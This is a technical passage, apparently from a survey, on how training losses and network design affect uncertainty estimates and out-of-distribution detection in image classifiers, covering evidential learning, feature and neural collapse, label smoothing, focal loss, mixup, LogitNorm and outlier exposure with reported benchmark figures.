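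Removing the penalty from Sensoy's method helped the network separate OOD images from familiar ones, but made its level of uncertainty less sensible. Average evidence on OOD images rose from 29 units with the penalty to 471 without it. With ten classes, those averages correspond to vacuities of about 0.26 and 0.02, so the network without the penalty was nearly certain about unfamiliar images.

The penalty helped with noisy images. With moderate noise added to the CIFAR-10 test set, R-EDL classified 45.7% of images correctly, compared with 44.2% for Re-EDL. R-EDL was also better at telling noisy images from clean ones.

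The best activation function in these experiments also differed from Pandey and Yu's. Softplus gave a mean AUPR of 85.5, compared with 82.4 for the exponential and 81.8 for ReLU, and softplus and the exponential had similar accuracy. The experiments used ten classes and no penalty, so training was unlikely to stall with either of those two. The exponential seems most useful for learning many classes, while softplus may give better uncertainty scores when learning is easy. ReLU did worst in both groups' main comparisons.

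### The same problem in regression

Evidential regression has a flat region too. Amini and colleagues' network computes its parameter α by applying softplus to a raw output and adding 1, and both of its uncertainty estimates grow without limit as α approaches 1. At a raw output of −5, α is 1.0067 and the softplus slope is again only 0.0067, so the network learns little about α when its uncertainty is highest.

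*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) traces this problem to activation functions that keep the parameters non-negative and proves that it also affects networks that predict several numbers at once. Its remedy, like the one for classification, is an extra loss term whose gradient does not vanish.

*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to an intervention, has a related problem even though its evidence comes from a model of data density. The gradient vanishes as the estimated log-density falls towards minus infinity. The method adds a loss term based on distances between pairs of samples to keep the gradient above zero.

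### What this does to detection

When training stalls, familiar inputs get vacuities near 1, which are meant for OOD inputs. Suppose every OOD input and a fifth of familiar inputs have a vacuity of 1, and the other familiar inputs have lower vacuities. The AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which looks good, but any threshold that catches the OOD inputs also flags a fifth of the familiar ones.

Pandey and Yu measured AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the OOD set. Vacuity scored 0.74 with ReLU, 0.81 with softplus and 0.88 with the exponential, while the top probability of an ordinary softmax network scored 0.87. The correction raised the exponential's score by only 0.003.

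It made a much larger difference when training was going badly. In the extended experiments, with five images per class and λ = 1, AUROC rose from 0.633 to 0.882. The detection score was one minus the top probability, so the result shows better detection but not necessarily better vacuity.

The Re-EDL paper also varied the weight of the penalty in Sensoy's method on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 0 to 5 lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 32.5% and mean detection AUPR from 84.5 to 46.5.

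### Warning signs during training

Several checks can reveal stalled learning before anyone tests the network on OOD data:

- **Failure to fit a handful of examples.** An ordinary classifier can usually memorise four images within a few iterations. If an evidential version of the same network cannot, the output layer or the loss is probably at fault.
- **Training examples with almost no evidence.** Under ReLU, these are the examples whose raw outputs are all zero or negative. Under softplus or the exponential, a vacuity above 0.99 is a reasonable cut-off. It is worth recording the count at each epoch and checking whether the same examples stay stuck.
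- **A loss that settles at its zero-evidence value.** For the plug-in log loss, this is ln K, or 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. For Sensoy's squared error, it is about 1 in both cases.
- **Low accuracy with good calibration.** At λ = 1 on CIFAR-100, an uncorrected evidential network had a calibration error of just 1.6% but an accuracy of 34.3%. The corrected network had an accuracy of about 70% and a calibration error of 26.4%, because it was underconfident.
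- **Large differences between runs.** In the extended experiments, ReLU's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 19.5% with a standard deviation of 13 points, while the other activation functions varied by less than half a point.
- **A sudden drop as the penalty rises.** With a constant penalty weight of 1, Sensoy's method reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% when the weight rose to 1 over the first ten epochs. A drop like this suggests the early loss of evidence that the gradual schedule is meant to prevent.

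When vacuity is high, training accuracy helps identify the cause. If accuracy is close to that of a softmax network, the penalty weight is probably just setting a high level of uncertainty. If it is far below, the network has probably stopped learning from part of its training set.

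## Why can an unfamiliar input receive as much confidence as a familiar one?

An evidential loss is computed only on the training examples, so it doesn't constrain how much evidence the model outputs for unfamiliar inputs. A digit classifier's uncertainty about a photograph of a cat depends on how the classifier extrapolates, which depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure.

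Carlotti and colleagues describe standard evidential learning as systematically overconfident on OOD inputs. Their formula for the optimum covers only the training points, so the overconfidence must have some further cause. One possible cause is that the network's outputs keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. Another is that its layers map an unfamiliar input to the same internal features as a familiar one.

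### Evidence that grows with distance from the data

Each raw output of a ReLU network eventually changes at a constant rate along a straight line from the origin. The theorem of Hein and colleagues relies on this fact, which also holds for an evidential network built from ReLU units. Suppose such a network has ten classes, its raw output for one class is 0.5t, where t is the distance along the line, and the other nine classes get almost no evidence.

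| Distance t | Raw output | Evidence (exponential) | Vacuity (exponential) | Evidence (ReLU) | Vacuity (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.50 |

The network becomes more certain as the input becomes less familiar. A ReLU output delays this, but its vacuity still falls to 0.09 by t = 200. Penalties on evidence don't stop the evidence from growing either, because they also apply only to training inputs.

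However, evidence does not grow in every direction. Softmax confidence depends on the gaps between raw outputs, whereas evidence depends on the raw outputs themselves. The next table shows what happens far from the data with three classes, for different rates of change in the raw outputs per unit of distance.

| Rates of the three raw outputs | Top softmax probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.2, −0.3 | tends to 1 | tends to 0 |
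| 0.5, 0.5, −0.3 | stays below 1 | tends to 0 |
| −0.2, −0.5, −0.9 | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | levels off | levels off |

In the third row, the evidential network correctly assigns high uncertainty where a softmax network would be certain. Evidence grows without limit only if at least one raw output has a positive rate. If ten rates were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten would be negative in only one direction out of 1,024. Real rates are not independent, so this is a rough guide at best. A last layer that caps evidence, such as Tang and colleagues' cosine layer, prevents unlimited growth, but an unfamiliar input can still reach the cap.

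Radial basis function networks do become unsure far from the data, and Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is enough. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γr²), where r is the distance to a stored training point and γ sets how fast the terms decay. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

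Here A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.6 is enough. An evidential version would also need a suitable activation function, because its raw outputs would tend to 0. ReLU would turn them into zero evidence, giving a vacuity of 1, but the exponential would turn them into one unit of evidence per class, and vacuity would never rise above 0.5.

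Hein and colleagues tested how much protection the bounds on pixel values give by scaling up each of a set of random noise images until a softmax network's top probability reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the allowed maximum, but after clipping to the valid range, at least 98.7% of them still got a top probability above 95%. The clipped images are valid but unusual, since noise scaled by 8.1 and then clipped is nearly 90% white.

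Ordinary unfamiliar photographs caused less overconfidence. The CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 0.95 on new CIFAR-10 images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. When Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of noise images for the inputs with the highest confidence, the average rose to 1.00 and the AUROC fell to 0.035, far worse than guessing. Meaningless images that receive extreme confidence therefore exist within the valid pixel range and are easy to find with a deliberate search. Extrapolation along a line explains errors on natural photographs less well, because these photographs are not especially far from the training data in this sense.

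### Feature collapse

The last layer of a network computes evidence from a feature vector, the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce. If images of a cat and a handwritten 3 have the same feature vector, they get the same evidence. Changing the last layer or the uncertainty score cannot separate them unless the score also uses earlier layers.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, named this effect *feature collapse*. They explain it with a problem that has two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, both usually between −3 and 3. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors, so the best classifier ignores x₂. Now consider the input (1, 1000). It is unlike anything in the training data, but a network that has discarded x₂ gives it the same features as (1, 0).

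Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ means. An extreme value matters if x₂ is a patient's blood test result, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, so a detector can't learn from the training data whether to flag the input.

An ordinary classification loss allows the network to discard x₂ but doesn't require it to. Some uncertainty-aware losses reward collapse, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They studied deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. A Gaussian process's uncertainty rises with distance from the training points, so it should be well suited to OOD detection. But the training loss for deep kernel learning includes the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix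 of similarities between training points.

With two training points of similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, that determinant is 1.1² − k². It falls from 1.21 when the points have nothing in common (k = 0) to 0.21 when their features are identical (k = 1), so the network can lower the loss by moving features together. In a two-dimensional example with two clusters of training points, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane almost onto a line, and it mapped one point far from both clusters onto the training data.

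Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tested image networks for the same effect. They trained three networks on MNIST with extra ambiguous digits, then measured the density of training features around each new image's features. The densities for pictures of clothing overlapped with those for digits in two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, but not in a ResNet-18 with a constraint meant to preserve distances. The ResNet differs from the others in much more than the constraint, so this comparison shows that collapse varies between networks but not what prevents it.

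### Can a constraint on distances prevent collapse?

The usual remedy is to make the feature map f roughly preserve distances between inputs. In its strict form, the *bi-Lipschitz* condition, there are two positive constants L and U such that, for any inputs x and x′:

L · distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ U · distance(x, x′)

The lower bound prevents collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. The upper bound keeps small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features, which would hurt accuracy on new images.

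DUQ, the 2020 method, tries to keep its output sensitive to changes in the input with a two-sided penalty that pulls the size of the output's gradient towards 1. A one-sided penalty, which only limits large gradients, isn't enough, because a constant function satisfies it while giving every input the same output. On a two-dimensional test problem, the two-sided penalty gave high uncertainty away from the data, and the one-sided penalty did much worse. But van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the two-sided penalty works speculative, because it has no effect on directions in which the output is already flat. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of size 1 everywhere and still ignores x₂.

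The penalty also makes training difficult. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network at first failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. DUQ's detection scores later varied by more than 6 points between runs, while those of methods based on feature density varied by less than 2.

*Spectral normalisation* is faster and more stable. It rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch a vector. This alone gives only the upper bound, so researchers combine it with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The block then computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c, the block multiplies them by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c.

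This guarantee is weak. With c = 0.5, each block can halve a distance, so ten blocks can shrink it about a thousandfold. With c above 1, there is no positive lower bound. In their 2021 method, DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues let each layer stretch vectors by a factor of up to 3, the lowest setting that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. They also acknowledge that the layers that reduce an image's resolution do not satisfy the condition. Reversible networks can guarantee it, but they use far more memory and are hard to train.

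The main evidence for constraints is a test with CIFAR-10 as the training set and images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution set. Two deep kernel methods had AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876 without constraints, and 0.959 and 0.958 with them. But the unconstrained versions used VGG-19 and the constrained versions used a Wide ResNet. The architecture may explain much of the gain, because an ordinary softmax Wide ResNet without constraints scored 0.932.

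Mukhoti and colleagues give a fuller comparison, with the same Wide ResNet design throughout and 25 runs per method. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the numbers are AUROCs:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, no constraint | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ: gradient penalty, distance to class centres | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP: spectral normalisation, Gaussian process | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
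| DDU: spectral normalisation, feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, no constraint | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DUQ did worse than the plain network on all three datasets, and SNGP did better on only two. DDU did best among the single networks, but it changes the score as well as the features. The results suggest that a constraint can help when paired with a suitable score but is not enough by itself. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, repeats a similar warning from earlier work that the reliability of these methods is sensitive to architecture and training choices.

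Preserving distances also doesn't help if the last layer extrapolates badly. SNGP approximates its Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features. In a one-dimensional example with 1,000 training points, its predictions were very uncertain in regions without data. With a million training points covering the same range as the first 1,000, its predictions in the empty regions became almost certain too. DUE uses a different approximation, and its uncertainty in the empty regions was similar for both training set sizes.

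A more basic objection is that pixel distances need not match differences in what images show. Shifting a photograph slightly can change most of its pixels without changing what it shows, while a small change to a few pixels can turn one digit into another. A network that preserved pixel distances exactly would be a poor classifier. Any useful constraint must let the network discard some differences, and choosing which ones raises the blood-test problem again.

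### Networks trained on a single domain

A network trained on nothing but microscope images of tissue has no use for features that distinguish microscope images from other pictures. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that such a network will lose this information. Their theorem assumes that training minimises

(information the features keep about the image) − β · (information they keep about the label)

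Information about the domain makes the first term larger. If every training image comes from the same domain and the domain features are independent of the class features, this information adds nothing to the second term, so the best solution keeps none of it. The theorem describes an idealised extreme, because ordinary training does not explicitly include the first term, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not happen in practice.

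Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 datasets, including satellite images, diseased leaves, playing cards and yoga poses. For each, they held out a third of the classes as OOD inputs from the same domain, and used digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and other images as OOD inputs from different domains. They repeated this with five random choices of classes. The table shows the average FPR@95 (lower is better) for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, before and after fine-tuning on a single domain. The averages exclude a dataset of rocks, which they treat as an outlier.

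| Network and score | Held-out classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, distance to nearest training features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned, distance to nearest training features | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis distance | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned, top softmax probability | 65.4% | 43.0% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the theory because they use the same architecture and type of score. Fine-tuning made the detector better at recognising new classes within the domain but much worse at rejecting images from outside it.

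The other rows suggest that the collapse is only partial. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. On the same fine-tuned networks, its error rate was less than half that of the top softmax probability. Much of the information about the domain was therefore still in the features, but the softmax output did not use it. Yang and colleagues did not measure the lost information directly.

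The failures also varied widely between OOD sets. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on colon tissue, top softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 53%. The paper's abstract gives this figure for MNIST, but its results table lists 38% for MNIST, 96% for textures and 3% for chest X-rays.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues keep the original DINOv2 as a filter. An image goes to the fine-tuned network's detector only if its original DINOv2 features are close enough to those of the training images. With a nearest-neighbour detector on the fine-tuned DINOv2, the filter lowered the error rate on other domains from 25.4% to 3.2% but raised it slightly on held-out classes, from 61.9% to 65.2%. The filter worked poorly on the rock dataset, where unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, made its threshold too loose.

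### Neural collapse

*Neural collapse* has a similar name but concerns familiar inputs. Late in training, the features of each class converge towards their mean. The class means spread out until they are equally far apart, and the last layer's weights line up with them. The network then in effect assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

Training that pulls images closer to their class mean could help or harm OOD detection. Suppose familiar images lie about 1 unit from their class mean and OOD images about 3 units. If training shrinks the first distance to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, the two groups become easier to separate. If it shrinks both to 0.1, the difference disappears, a failure called feature collapse.

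*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) found that neural collapse helps OOD detection. The researchers measured the degree of collapse in different layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested each layer on four OOD datasets. Layers with more collapse were better for OOD detection (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for learning to classify new categories (−0.60). Later layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that collapse causes better detection. Harun and colleagues also cite an experiment in which scaling all feature vectors to the same length induced neural collapse and made familiar and OOD inputs easier to separate.

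*Don't Collapse Your Features*, from May 2026, reports the opposite. It tests *centre loss*, an extra training term that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. The main network is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The detector uses a small network, trained on CIFAR-10 images, house numbers and noise, to combine Mahalanobis distance with two other scores.

| OOD set | AUROC with centre loss | AUROC without |
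|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| 50 classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| Random noise | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.937 | 0.948 |

Centre loss made the classes about three times as compact by the study's own measure and raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%. The paper suggests that centre loss reduced the space between classes and distorted the estimate of normal variation used to compute Mahalanobis distance, but it tests neither explanation.

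The difference of 0.012 is also smaller than the variation between runs. Five runs with centre loss had average AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.945. The single run without centre loss scored higher than all five, which suggests an effect, but confirming it would take several runs of each version.

The same study includes an evidential network with ReLU evidence, scored by vacuity and trained without centre loss. Its average AUROC was 0.858, slightly below the 0.867 of an ordinary softmax network. It was better at detecting noise (0.937 against 0.914) but worse on house numbers (0.843 against 0.859) and CIFAR-100 (0.795 against 0.827). Its accuracy was only 82.0% and its calibration error 0.19, compared with 87.1% and 0.02 for softmax. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, so these baselines were probably undertrained, and training with ReLU evidence is especially prone to stalling. The comparison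 is therefore weak evidence about evidential losses in general. Neither baseline can be fairly compared with the paper's own detector, which learned from examples of house numbers and noise.

The choice of detector may explain part of the disagreement about neural collapse. Harun and colleagues used an energy score, which depends only on the logits, while the centre-loss study relied heavily on Mahalanobis distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detectors on networks trained on four image datasets. Scores based on class means or decision boundaries did better when collapse was strong, while scores based on gradients or the overall shape of the feature distribution did better when it was weak. Detector rankings also tended to be similar across networks with similar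 degrees of collapse, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

They then used measurements of collapse, and no OOD data, to choose detectors for a new architecture. Compared with always using the best single detector, this reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. However, the method picks a shortlist, and the test counts only the best detector on that list, which gives the method an advantage over a single fixed choice.

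Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also note that neural collapse often occurs on the training images but not on new images of the same classes. A detector has to separate OOD inputs from those new images, and tight training clusters can make it wrongly flag the ones that fall just outside the clusters.

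## Do label smoothing, focal loss and outlier training help or harm detection?

Label smoothing, focal loss, mixup and outlier exposure change how confident an ordinary softmax classifier becomes, without training it to predict a second-order distribution. Many standard training recipes include at least one of them. They often affect calibration and OOD detection differently. In one set of experiments, moderate label smoothing improved calibration but worsened detection, while outlier exposure improved detection but slightly worsened calibration.

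### Label smoothing

The ordinary loss, −ln p_c, keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so training keeps widening the gap between that class's logit and the others. Label smoothing removes this incentive. It takes a small share ε of the label and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

target for class k = (1 − ε) · y_k + ε/K

With ten classes and label smoothing of ε = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these targets, which makes the correct class 91 times as likely as any other and requires a logit gap of ln 91, or about 4.5. This optimum is the same for every training image, whether it shows a truck clearly or half hidden behind a tree. Training therefore pushes every gap toward 4.5, even when that means narrowing it.

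Label smoothing can harm a detector by shrinking the gaps of familiar inputs more than those of OOD inputs, because the loss acts directly only on training inputs. Shrinking every gap in proportion would barely change the ranking. Suppose three familiar images have gaps of 6, 9 and 12, and three OOD images have gaps of 3, 4 and 5. A detector that flags small gaps separates them perfectly. If smoothing moves the familiar gaps to 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6 and leaves the OOD gaps unchanged, the OOD image with a gap of 5 looks more familiar than any familiar image, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.67.

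Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how label smoothing affects calibration and OOD detection. They trained Wide ResNets on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a range of smoothing levels and tested each network on five OOD sets. Calibration improved with smoothing up to a point and then got worse. AUROC fell at every smoothing level, and fell further as smoothing increased. For the networks trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply once smoothing passed the best level for calibration.

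They also tried distillation, which trains a "student" network on the probabilities predicted by a "teacher" network. Distillation softens the labels too, but it gives each image its own target. The students detected OOD inputs about as well as their teachers, so soft targets don't seem harmful in general. The harm more likely comes from giving every image of a class the same target.

### Why smoothing can favour confident mistakes

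Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, studied a related task, in which a classifier rejects the predictions it is least sure of so that it makes fewer mistakes on the rest. They compared the gradients of the two losses. For the top logit, smoothing adds

ε · (q − 1/K)

to the gradient, where q is the true probability that the network's prediction is right. A positive gradient pushes the logit down. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the added term is 0.09 when the prediction is certain to be right and −0.01 when it is certain to be wrong. So if an ordinary network is equally confident in a right answer and a wrong one, smoothing lowers the top logit for the right answer and very slightly raises it for the wrong one.

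To test this on inputs the network had learned less well, Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. They then kept the 10% of a ResNet-50's predictions with the highest confidence.

| Smoothing level | Errors on photographs | Sketches kept | Errors on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 1,148 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 2,280 | 549 |
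| 0.3 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 |

With label smoothing at the common setting of 0.1, confident errors on sketches quadrupled. In a transformer, they nearly tripled, from 35 to 102. On photographs alone, keeping errors to at most 1% of accepted predictions would have required rejecting nearly all of the smoothed networks' predictions.

The sketches still belong to the training classes, so these results concern a change of style, not OOD inputs in the usual sense. Xia and colleagues left OOD detection to later work. Their explanation may also apply to OOD inputs, since no training signal directly lowers the top logit of such an input, but the direct evidence comes from Lee and Cheon's experiments.

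Dividing the top logit by the size of the whole logit vector recovered most of the ability to reject mistakes that networks lost through label smoothing. This method uses the fact that wrong predictions in the smoothed networks had larger top logits than right ones with the same softmax probability. It made little difference for networks trained without smoothing.

### Focal loss and calibration penalties

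Focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as an example becomes easier:

L = −(1 − p_c)^γ · ln p_c

With γ = 0, focal loss is the ordinary loss. With γ = 2, the gradient on the correct class's logit is about 60% of its ordinary size when p_c is 0.5, but only 3% when p_c is 0.9. Training therefore almost stops widening the gap between that logit and the others once the model classifies an image well. Unlike label smoothing, focal loss doesn't shrink gaps that are already large, because the loss on an image whose label never varies keeps falling as the gap grows.

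When labels do vary, focal loss favours less confident forecasts. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the forecast with the lowest expected focal loss is about 58%, so focal loss is not strictly proper. This bias towards 50% can offset a network's overconfidence. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that focal loss lowered the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7% for a ResNet-110 and from 8.0% to 1.4% for a DenseNet.

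Focal loss's effect on OOD detection is less clear, because the OOD comparison leaves it out. *Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) offers some indirect evidence by testing the opposite approach, a loss that gives extra reward to examples the network already classifies well. In one comparison, this loss reduced the FPR@95 from 75.1% to 71.9%. With label smoothing added to both losses, and with MNIST as the in-distribution set and pictures of clothing as the OOD set, it reduced the rate from 8.1% to 0.95%. Easy examples may therefore help a network learn something useful for detection, which focal loss would give up, but this remains a guess until someone compares the two losses directly.

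A more direct approach adds an estimate of the calibration error to the loss:

L = −ln p_c + λ · (estimated calibration error)

The simplest estimate of calibration error is the difference between average confidence and accuracy in a batch of training images. If 90% of predictions are right and average confidence is 97%, the penalty adds 0.07λ to the loss. It doesn't account for which images deserve less confidence. Late in training, networks often classify nearly every training image correctly. The penalty is then smallest when average confidence is also nearly 100%, so it doesn't discourage overconfidence on new images unless it is computed on held-out data.

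Another option is to penalise the size of the logits with the loss L = −ln p_c + λ‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the length of the logit vector. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that this type of penalty improves calibration. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a top probability of 0.905 and a logit gap of 4.45, which is almost exactly the optimum for label smoothing at 0.1. This optimum is also the same for every training image, so the penalty probably shares label smoothing's weakness.

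### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, a and b, and blends their labels in the same proportion m:

x = m · x_a + (1 − m) · x_b, y = m · y_a + (1 − m) · y_b

Mixup blends each pair of images in a random proportion. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, which the network matches when the two logits differ by only 0.85. CutMix, a variant, pastes a patch of one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area.

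Zhu and colleagues found that mixup improved calibration on CIFAR, but Krumpl and colleagues found that it made calibration on ImageNet much worse. The table shows five of their ResNet-50 networks. The AUROC is an average over 21 detectors and eight OOD sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 3.5% | 0.889 |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4% | 0.841 |
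| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 0.797 |
| TorchVision 2 (combined recipe) | 80.9% | 41.3% | 0.743 |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 2.9% | 0.881 |

The TorchVision 2 network must be badly underconfident. Only 19% of its predictions are wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most 19 points of its calibration error. This suggests why mixup helped in one study and hurt in the other. The CIFAR-100 networks started out very overconfident, so lowering their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy. The ordinary ImageNet network was already well calibrated, so lowering its confidence made it underconfident.

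Krumpl and colleagues found that detection also got worse on ImageNet. Mixup, CutMix and the combined recipe compressed the networks' features and narrowed the range of their top logits, so familiar and OOD inputs overlapped more. This most affected detectors that rely on the logits or on particular activation patterns, and had less effect on those that use distances or feature statistics. RegMixup, which adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss on unblended images instead of replacing it, avoided nearly all of the harm. Blending images therefore seems less harmful than removing the ordinary loss.

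### LogitNorm

LogitNorm divides the logits by their length, and by a fixed temperature T, before computing the training loss:

L = −ln softmax(z / (T · ‖z‖))_c

Under LogitNorm, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) have the same loss because they point in the same direction. The network therefore can't lower its loss by scaling up all its logits, a change that could also inflate its confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

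Zhu and colleagues tested LogitNorm with three network designs and six OOD sets. Average AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.05 to 0.09 on CIFAR-100. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it went from 0.780 to 0.866.

Calibration is a separate matter, and the probabilities computed from normalised logits depend heavily on the temperature T. With ten classes and a logit vector of length 1, the largest logit can exceed the second largest by at most 1.05, so the top probability can't exceed 0.24 at T = 1. At T = 0.04, dividing by T raises the maximum gap to 26, and the top probability can be almost exactly 1.

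### Outlier exposure

None of the losses so far use OOD examples. Outlier exposure does, as Prior Networks do, but with an ordinary softmax output. It asks for equal probabilities on a set of training outliers:

L = average of −ln p_c over familiar inputs + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k over outliers

The outlier term is lowest when all the logits are equal, which with ten classes means a top probability of 0.1. Lee and Cheon point out that label smoothing also pushes the network towards equal probabilities, but on familiar images. In that sense, it trains the network to treat those images a little like outliers.

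Outlier exposure works best on OOD inputs that resemble the training outliers. Lee and Cheon used Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, then distilled that network into a student trained without outliers.

| OOD test set | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, student |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.952 | 0.960 |
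| House numbers | 0.942 | 0.945 |
| MNIST | 0.843 | 0.910 |

The perfect score on Tiny ImageNet is weak evidence of how well the method detects unknown inputs, because the training outliers came from the same dataset. Detection was much weaker on MNIST digits, which look nothing like natural photographs. Adding MNIST to the training outliers made detection almost perfect on all five sets, but this requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

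Exposure also worsened performance on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6% and calibration error rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. Both changes were smaller on CIFAR-10. Distillation reversed them, and the CIFAR-100 student had an accuracy of 76.8% and a calibration error of 10.6%.

A variant trains the *energy* of the logits, E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k), which tends to be lower for familiar inputs. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it replaces the outlier term with two penalties:

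max(0, E_familiar − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E_outlier)²

With m_in = −10 and m_out = −5, a familiar image with an energy of −7 gets a penalty of 9, and an outlier with the same energy gets a penalty of 4. The penalty is zero for familiar images with energy below −10 and outliers with energy above −5. This loss separates the two groups without requiring the model to give all classes equal probability on outliers.

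### Rejecting mistakes and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Users of a classifier usually want to reject both its mistakes and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. Zhu and colleagues show that the best rules for the two differ. To catch mistakes, a system should reject an input when the probability of its most likely class is too low. To catch OOD inputs, it should reject an input when inputs like it are too rare in familiar data relative to OOD data.

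Suppose each input is a single number. One class is centred on −2 and the other on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. OOD inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10 and are as common as in-distribution inputs.

| Input | Probability of the likelier class | Familiar density ÷ OOD density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1.0000 | 0.001 |

A system that requires 90% confidence rejects 0 and accepts 6. The best OOD detector rejects inputs with a ratio below 1, so it accepts 0 and rejects 6. Outlier exposure pushes a network towards the ratio that detector uses, because it teaches the network to separate the familiar set from the outliers. That can make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones within the familiar set.

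Zhu and colleagues measured how well each method detected a network's misclassifications. The table gives their AUROCs for a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, with OOD results where their comparison includes them. The detection score is the top softmax probability unless the row lists another.

| Training and score | Own mistakes | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.849 | 0.742 |
| Ordinary, energy | 0.768 | 0.764 |
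| Ordinary, largest logit | 0.777 | 0.766 |
| Label smoothing | 0.824 | – |
| Mixup | 0.846 | – |
| Focal loss | 0.846 | – |
| Logit-size penalty | 0.821 | – |
| LogitNorm | 0.796 | 0.825 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.838 | – |

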